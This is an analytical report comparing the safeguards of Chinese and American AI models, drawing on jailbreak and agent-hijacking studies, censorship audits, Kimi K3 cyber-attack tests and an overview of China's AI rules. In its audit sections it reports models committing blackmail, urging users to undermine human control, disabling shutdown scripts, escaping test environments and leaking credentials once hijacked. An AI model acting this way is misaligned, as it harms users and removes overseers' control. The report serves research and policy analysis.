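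In conversations, the smaller gpt-oss model failed half as often as V3.1. But Meta's Llama failed more often than V3.1, and the French model was the worst. The three Chinese models failed 71% of the time on average and the four American ones 52%, but the American models ranged from 26% to 87%. So a buyer may learn something from a model's nationality, but much more from who developed it. Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to developers' priorities. Meta leaves much of the safety work to whoever builds on its models, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. The test also has weaknesses. A language model did the grading, the Google model is tiny, and Cisco sells protection against these attacks.

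Closed American models also differ widely in how easily they are hijacked. In Gray Swan's public contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This 17-fold difference is larger than the 12-fold difference CAISI found between R1-0528 and its American rivals, although the two tests are not directly comparable. Staff of several companies with an interest in the results, including Anthropic, helped write the paper. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026 (*Beam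 Model Technical Report*, 2026).

A test can also make a model look safer than it is if the attacks are old. When CAISI tried known hijacking attacks on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model resisted them much better than its predecessor had. Attacks that CAISI designed for the new model succeeded far more often than the known ones.

A DeepSeek model can even rank as safer than an American one, depending on which models are compared. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions. Without added protection, 41.91% of malicious instructions led to physical harm when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner and 47.74% when OpenAI's GPT-4o was. GPT-4o is more than a year older, so this result is weak evidence about the two countries.

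The models' ages don't explain CAISI's 2025 result, because R1-0528 and Opus 4 both came out in May 2025. DeepSeek's V3.1 came out later, yet NIST calls R1-0528 the company's most secure model. Hartford argues that DeepSeek's models did worse because the company spent less on safety training. That is plausible, but he gives no figures, and a small budget is a poor excuse for V4 Pro's failure against an attack that was already public.

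Other Chinese developers have also done better than DeepSeek, though the evidence is their own claims or selected examples. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 that they say blocks nearly all common threats. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) presents cases in which an Alibaba model answered safely and DeepSeek's did not. In one, V3 suggested bribery as a way to approach government officials. Another asked about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which China and the Philippines both claim, so "safe" in this test partly means politically acceptable in Beijing.

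### Political censorship

CAISI and others have found that DeepSeek's models mislead users about politics on Chinese subjects, a separate problem from complying with dangerous requests. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, asked in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found substantially more bias in R1. The slant seems confined to certain subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers stood out from those of mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, but not on 100 questions about American politics.

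A company that builds on DeepSeek's models can avoid any censorship applied only in DeepSeek's app and online service by running the weights itself, but it can't avoid censorship trained into the weights this way. CAISI ran the weights itself and still found censorship, which points to training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored only about 13% of them, which suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training.

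Unlike the other results, the audit of proprietary alignment found no unusual slant in the copy of R1 that Amazon's cloud service hosts. Amazon may run the model differently, or 100 questions may have been too few to detect a weaker effect. DeepSeek's own service may also add filtering to what is in the weights. Studies that use only that service cannot separate the two. One example is *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which asked R1 about 646 sensitive topics in Chinese.

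The evidence is also mixed on how much a model's answers depend on language. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese and was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers three Chinese chatbots and about 30 topics, reports almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Finished chatbots can have filters that downloaded weights lack, which might explain the difference. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant.

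### Effects on unrelated work

There is some evidence that the training behind DeepSeek's censorship of a few Chinese topics also affects its answers on other subjects. That would be a bigger problem than the censorship itself, which might not trouble a company that wants help with its accounts. Researchers at CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, asked DeepSeek V3.2 about matters such as human rights in Estonia and press freedom in the United States, and found that its answers drifted towards China and Beijing's official positions.

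For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to R1 and varied a phrase saying whom the code was for. It tried 121 variations and repeated each prompt five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. The phrases had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should have made no difference to the code. A language model graded the results, and its grades were 91% accurate on the 85 results that CrowdStrike checked by hand.

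CrowdStrike found security flaws in 27.2% of R1's programs when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt included no such detail. It also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drawing up a full plan for the program. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so no outside filter could have affected the results.

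Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its worst examples, since it gave no comparable figure for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Each variation produced only 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 flawed ones, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With samples this small, choosing the most dramatic of 121 variations is likely to exaggerate the effect. CrowdStrike also gives no result for the Islamic State, which was included in the variations and could have shown whether R1 writes worse code for any group it disapproves of.

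The refusals are harder to dismiss, because Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. No independent team seems to have published a replication. The study tested R1 rather than V4 Pro, so it is unclear whether the problem persists in V4 Pro.

### Political steering in American models

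American models have political slants too. Uren's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which gave answers claiming that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren found this funny, but it made him wonder about Grok's answers wherever Musk's interests are at stake. This is an anecdote rather than a measurement. Flattering an owner is less worrying than conforming to a ruling party, but in both cases users get answers that suit someone else.

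The US government has also tried to influence what models say. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of them. Under the order, the government, as the customer, decides what counts as neutral. But the order covers only federal purchases, so a company willing to lose government business can ignore it. Chinese content rules apply to services offered to the public, so a developer there has far less room to refuse.

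American models can also pick up Beijing's narratives without anyone ordering it. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers compared models' answers to the same questions in different languages. In 88.2% of cases, Claude Opus was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. For GPT-4o, the figure was 84%. In a wider audit of 37 countries, American models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. The researchers fear that the models pass on state-controlled media without showing where it came from. An American lead in capability would not fix this by itself, because the companies would still train on the same material.

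### Where user data goes

Hartford distinguishes three ways of using DeepSeek. Someone who uses the app or the company's online service sends their prompts to servers in China. Someone who uses an outside host has to trust that host, and someone who runs the weights on their own machine sends nothing to anyone. He accuses NIST of conflating these by counting downloads of the weights in a warning about national security. He is right that the privacy risks differ, and the risk of using DeepSeek's own app or online service is real. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with chat histories and secret keys in it. The security lapse exposed users to anyone who found the database, not just to the Chinese state.

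Hartford goes too far when he treats local weights as harmless. The weights don't send data by themselves, but an agent built on them can read email and run programs, and the hijacked agents in CAISI's tests leaked login credentials.

### Weak safeguards and deliberate sabotage

A model with weak safeguards will help almost anyone, including people who want to attack its developer's country. A sabotaged model would have hidden behaviour that its developer planted to harm particular users. American politicians have sometimes treated evidence of weak safeguards as evidence of sabotage. Representative Darin LaHood, who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Axios (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025) that he hoped CAISI's report would win support for banning AI that adversaries could use "for malign purposes". Uren reports that after CrowdStrike's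 study, LaHood said the Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that the cause might be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad side effects. For example, a model that learns to treat Falun Gong as bad may then do bad work whenever the name comes up. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to settle the cause. NIST's announcement doesn't report a backdoor either. The hijacked agents were following instructions that the testers had planted, and any attacker, Chinese or not, could plant similar ones.

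These findings can't rule out sabotage. CrowdStrike noticed the effect on code only by trying particular phrases, and testers would have missed any trigger they didn't think to try. Outsiders can at least keep searching DeepSeek's published weights for triggers, which they can't do with GPT-5 or Opus 4.

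## Kimi, GLM and the effect of publishing model weights

Most evaluations, including CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, mainly compare open-weight Chinese models with closed American ones, so a difference in safety could come from who built the model or from how they released it. Testers have had few alternatives, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis in which 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories outranked the best open American model on a public leaderboard.

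Keeping Chinese laboratories behind might improve safety if they build less safe models because they are Chinese. But if publishing the weights makes a model unsafe, American open-weight models have the same problem, and Chinese models that stay on their developers' servers do not.

### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a closed model can filter requests and answers, ban users who abuse the service, fix weaknesses as people find them, and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and run them on a private machine, and the developer cannot reach those copies. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities.

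A model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests when its weights are published, but anyone with the weights can retrain it. CAISI tests what a user can get from a model by prompting alone, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open model.

Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Unlike developers of open-weight models, xAI and Google can patch their models for every user at once, but this only helps if they do so quickly.

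Many people who use a large open model will rent it from a hosting company. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than a desktop computer can hold in memory. A hosting company can add filters and watch for abuse, much as the developer of a closed model does. But a customer who dislikes the filters can move to another host, and a criminal group or government with enough hardware can run the model itself.

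### Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, is the April 2026 assessment that Anthropic cites in its case for an American lead. It found that Moonshot's model had similar dual-use capability to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, meaning skills that serve both legitimate research and weapons work, but refused far fewer CBRN requests. The combination is more worrying than either result alone, because a model that knows little can answer everything without doing much harm. The evaluation also found that cheap retraining removed most of Kimi's remaining refusals.

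Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment between those dates. The main test was the simulated 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

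K3 can therefore attack a small, badly defended network by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test doesn't show how K3 would do against a company that was monitoring its network. K3 was also much weaker than the best American models at building exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a system. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of them on average.

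K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment can't show how those safeguards compare with American ones, because the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure what the models could do. It does show that the American models were more dangerous than K3 when their filters were off. Much of the difference in risk to the public comes from the filters and access rules around the American models, which their makers could not enforce if they published the weights.

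### GLM-5.2

Two evaluations of GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to disagree. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it, according to The Next Web.

The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop exploits without saying that the purpose was malicious, the model refused none of the ten tasks. It had evidently learned to refuse requests that state a malicious purpose, which offers modest protection because an attacker can leave the purpose out.

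CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a successful jailbreak didn't necessarily produce useful help.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking. None of the public attacks CAISI tried worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

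SaferAI's comparison model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. That is reassuring about misuse, but such refusals could also hinder a security team testing its own systems. A laboratory in any country that wants its model to be useful for such work has a reason to make it refuse less.

### Separating nationality from openness

The models fall into four groups.

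| | Chinese developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Closed | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |

Testers should isolate the effect of nationality by comparing models from different countries that are either all open or all closed. They should compare open and closed models from the same country to isolate the effect of openness, or ideally compare the same model with and without its developer's controls.

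*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close to the ideal comparison by testing Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service and on an outside host that ran the published weights without Moonshot's filter. In a scenario where K3 could commit blackmail, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and 22% to 26% on the outside host. K3 tried to persuade users to undermine human control in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on the outside host.

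These are large differences for one model from one company, but the filter may not account for all of them. The model could reason before answering in Agarwal's runs on Moonshot's service, but not in those on the outside host. K3's output also often described the blackmail scenario as a test, so the results are weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. One person did the audit, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

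Moonshot's filter was also crude. On Moonshot's service, K3 refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones. On the outside host, it refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. A customer might choose the outside host just to get work done, and lose the extra protection as a result.

Agarwal also ran the blackmail scenario on other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro committed blackmail in 98% of runs, GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. K3's rate was much closer to GPT-4o's than to V4 Pro's, even on the outside host. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, where a lower score is safer, both Chinese models did better (0.032 for V4 Pro and 0.048 for K3) than GPT-4o (0.053) and Sonnet (0.203). FAR.AI's attacks had worked on V4 Pro almost every time, so its good score reflects the choice of prompts more than the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

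Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared those three open models with Claude Opus 4.8, which did better than all of them. Nemotron and Opus are both American, so nationality can't explain the gap between them. Openness might explain it, but so might the effort Anthropic puts into safety training. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from a security firm, so the results need confirmation from someone with less at stake.

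CAISI could settle part of the question fairly easily. It already has versions of American models with their system-level filters switched off, but it used them only to measure capability. If it also ran its safeguard tests on those versions, the drop in refusals would show how much of the gap comes from filters. Adding the same filter to GLM-5.2 and measuring the rise in refusals would help check that result. Testing several open models from each country, matched for capability, would then show whether nationality makes any further difference. Giving every open model the same small amount of retraining would show how much of its protection survives.

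Until someone does this, the answer depends on the harm. Publishing the weights matters most for deliberate misuse by skilled people, because they can strip the refusals out of any open model, whichever country it comes from. The developer's training matters a great deal for hijacking, because the victim is a legitimate user who has no wish to weaken the model. GLM-5.2 shows that an open Chinese model can resist hijacking fairly well. Political censorship depends more on the developer's country than on whether the weights are published, and a closed Chinese model would be harder for outsiders to examine for it.

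### The case for and against publishing weights

Published weights let outsiders inspect a model, as they did with DeepSeek's, and UK AISI says some of its own safety research needs this kind of access. It also notes that users can build on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. This protects governments and companies outside the United States and China from depending on a single supplier.

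Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue has an interest in defending open models because his company depends on them, but Papadatos's reply overlooks that a hospital without access to the best closed models may have no strong alternative to an open one.

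The main argument against open weights is that they give defenders less time to prepare. On cyber tasks, open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. UK AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed systems, before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. An American lead has a safety benefit here if American companies keep their best models closed and defenders use the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a similar conclusion from the institute's results, describing a shrinking gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier". This view suits Anthropic's business, which sells access to closed models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

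Low prices add to the worry. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro is a weaker attacker, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several levels of access instead of a simple choice between open and closed, with more openness for models whose developers have shown that they are safe. Z.ai tried a mild version of this in August 2026. It judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*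 contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Two weeks may be enough to fix a few serious flaws, but it is short compared with a gap of four to seven months, and Z.ai can't limit who uses the weights once they are published.

### Release policies in the two countries

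The US government promotes open weights too. Its AI Action Plan encourages American developers to publish models, and OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta have all done so. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models, the Hindustan Times reported. The White House also has a voluntary scheme to review certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web. This is hard to reconcile with a policy that treats open Chinese models as a security threat.

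Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because testing only the released version would have missed what a determined attacker could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the retrained model was at most marginally better on biology benchmarks than existing open models, and that this contributed to the decision to publish. The comparison included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The test was stricter than most developers attempt, but when a model's risk is judged against existing open models, each open release raises the level of risk that the next developer can describe as nothing new. Chinese releases therefore make American ones easier to justify, and American releases do the same for Chinese ones.

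By April 2026, some observers thought that Chinese laboratories were giving up on open releases. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* pointed to two closed models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo, and blamed a shortage of money. Chinese developers have far less investment than American ones and can't easily charge for something they give away. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, replied that Alibaba did not represent the whole country and that openness had brought Chinese models users and influence that would be hard to give up.

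Events in the following months mostly supported Thorbecke's view. DeepSeek published V4 in April, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 after its July launch. However, there is some movement towards control. Alibaba and ByteDance keep their best models closed, and TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's custom licence requires some hosting businesses to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. The licence terms are commercial conditions rather than safety rules, and someone planning a cyberattack would ignore them.

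Beijing may yet restrict the release of open models. China's Ministry of Commerce has met leading developers to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report discussed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. In July, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. If it restricts open releases, the supply of strong models without enforceable safeguards could shrink sharply, since Chinese laboratories publish nearly all of the up-to-date ones.

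## China's AI rules and the safety practice of its laboratories

Chinese developers face more rules than American ones when they offer chatbots and other AI services to the public, though warnings that safety rules would hand China the lead usually assume they face fewer. But China's binding rules mainly cover what these services produce and how they affect their users. China relies mainly on guidance and voluntary promises to address the dangers that most worry frontier safety researchers, such as help with weapons or an AI system that escapes human control.

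### What a developer must do before and after release

China's main rules on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the approval process in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Those approvals were essentially licences, but the process has since become more like registration. Companies still have to run a series of tests and submit the results. Sheehan said the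 overwhelming majority of the staff time goes on political content and social issues, because the state wants to extend its control of online information to AI.

Companies have other duties after release. They must label AI-generated material, which helps people recognise fake images and videos. The CAC has penalised the video editor CapCut and the apps Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for labelling violations, according to Agentic Phenomenology's news digest *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026). As Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

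China's newest binding AI rules cover human-like services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Five government bodies issued the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules ban AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Article 13 requires companies to promptly identify security risks to their users and respond to them, and that Article 19 requires a convenient way for users to leave.

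Under separate measures from March 2026, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work. Certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review.

American federal law has no equivalent to this system. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that state laws, such as California's, and companies' own safety policies apply instead. The federal government has still intervened in frontier releases. After Anthropic built Mythos Preview, the White House created what the analyst Dean Ball, quoted in ChinaTalk, calls a de facto licensing regime for frontier models. An ordinary chatbot therefore faces more government control in China, but by mid-2026 an exceptionally capable model could also face considerable control in the United States.

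Strict content rules also don't guarantee strong safeguards against other harms. Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, used a simple jailbreak to get instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives from R1, a model made by DeepSeek, which a scientist quoted in *Nature* had praised as the world's most regulated AI company. The project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the jailbreak took about five minutes, whereas UK AISI needed up to seven hours to break some of the models it tested. The tests differed, and the project's was informal. But DeepSeek's own technical papers also report that its model's jailbreak rate was up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

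### Frontier risks in guidance and standards

TC260, the committee that writes China's main AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance, published the latest version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. Its list of risks includes many that American laboratories also study. For example, a model might take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also asks whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

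Although China specialises in open-weight models, TC260 acknowledges in the framework that people can remove or weaken these models' safeguards and that developers can't fix every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit them.

An appendix explains how to manage agents, according to OhmyNews. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk actions, and the operator should revoke the agent's credentials when retiring it. These are practical precautions against the kind of hijacking CAISI demonstrated with DeepSeek's models.

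But the framework covers much more than catastrophic risk. It includes threats to the state's ideological security, and it counts foreign export controls as a risk to the supply of chips and software. It also describes promoting innovation as the first priority, so a Chinese official could cite it to support either caution or speed.

The framework is guidance, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version was not binding but thought it might preview future standards and regulations. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that version 3.0 imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require a frontier developer to assess what a powerful model could do, or to publish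 the results.

Standards could turn some of this guidance into firmer expectations. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260's six priorities for the year include agent safety and AI guardrails, but none specifically covers tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

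China is closest to binding frontier rules on agents. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

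In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments on agent safety in an effort led by the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body.

| Measure | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Political and social content | Binding |
| Labelling rules | Deceptive AI-generated material | Binding |
| Incident reporting rules, 2025 | Serious cybersecurity incidents | Binding, with reports to the authorities only |
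| Ethics review measures, March 2026 | Ethical risks, including effects on behaviour and health | Binding |
| Human-like AI rules, July 2026 | Harm to users, especially minors | Binding |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Agents that act improperly | Government policy, with a mandatory standard in drafting |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Many risks, including loss of control | Guidance |
| Agent safety commitments, February 2026 | Agent safety | Voluntary |

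### Who tests the models

China has no single equivalent of UK AISI or CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to such institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Paul Triolo instead describes it as a network of existing organisations in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He argues that foreign observers were wrong to look for one central institute, because Beijing often divides work on strategic technologies among overlapping bodies.

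Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in that network. It trains large models, so its staff understand how they work, and it runs OpenCompass, a system for comparing models on hundreds of benchmarks. But he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions. Its own models also compete with those it might have to evaluate.

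The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs AI safety tests that companies can register for, according to Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its safety benchmark had covered content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. In February 2026, CAICT added agents, risks in industries such as energy and finance, and a frontier category that includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse.

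It is unclear when CAICT will publish results for all of these. Concordia AI reports that the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (invented facts) and the security of coding models. For the first half of 2026, CAICT announced tests on only some of the new risks. In early results, agents that run on personal devices rarely generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This would be expected if developers had trained them mainly to pass content tests.

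CAICT generally publishes its results without naming the companies. That may encourage companies to take part, and regulators can still learn about weaknesses common to the industry. But a customer can't use the results to choose a safer model, and a company with poor results has little to fear from the public.

### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic found that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety results, and none had published results on CBRN weapons. SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine models had results available by launch. The two findings aren't directly comparable because SemiAnalysis counted models rather than laboratories.

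SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a specific model and reported a number or a substantive finding, for example on jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), general claims about safety training didn't count, and results for a main model didn't count for versions released in other sizes. A company that published thorough tests of its best model and then released nine smaller versions would score only 10%. The total also included 116 research models. So the 3.6% figure probably understates disclosure for the models that matter most.

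SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure, so its count can't show how large the gap between the countries is. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some major launches, but they might also score poorly if someone counted every minor version.

It also found, more importantly for frontier risk, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together. Outsiders therefore can't check the full range of dangers from these companies' own reports. This doesn't prove that the CBRN finding from 2025 still holds, because a company could have published results on one of these dangers but not the others.

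Chinese developers disclose some problems. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found accounts in their technical papers of agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed another organisation. This could mean that no such incident has happened or that the companies haven't reported one. Chinese models can evidently get around some controls. Researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a UK AISI test environment in August 2026, according to The Standard.

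China also produces a substantial amount of safety research, though much less of it appears in companies' release reports. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety and identified 11 key research groups. That count is old and doesn't measure how often developers used the research.

In an Asia Society report, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that he found at the 2026 World AI Conference that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, which they saw as a burden, rather than as a research priority. They gave little priority to loss of control, and regulators paid comparatively little attention to misuse involving weapons. In the same report, Triolo describes a major change in thinking since the previous year's conference. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo's evidence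 comes mostly from research institutes, while Graylin describes the companies that release the strongest models. Both rely largely on conversations and presentations at an event where speakers had an interest in how foreigners saw them.

### Why the companies do so little in public

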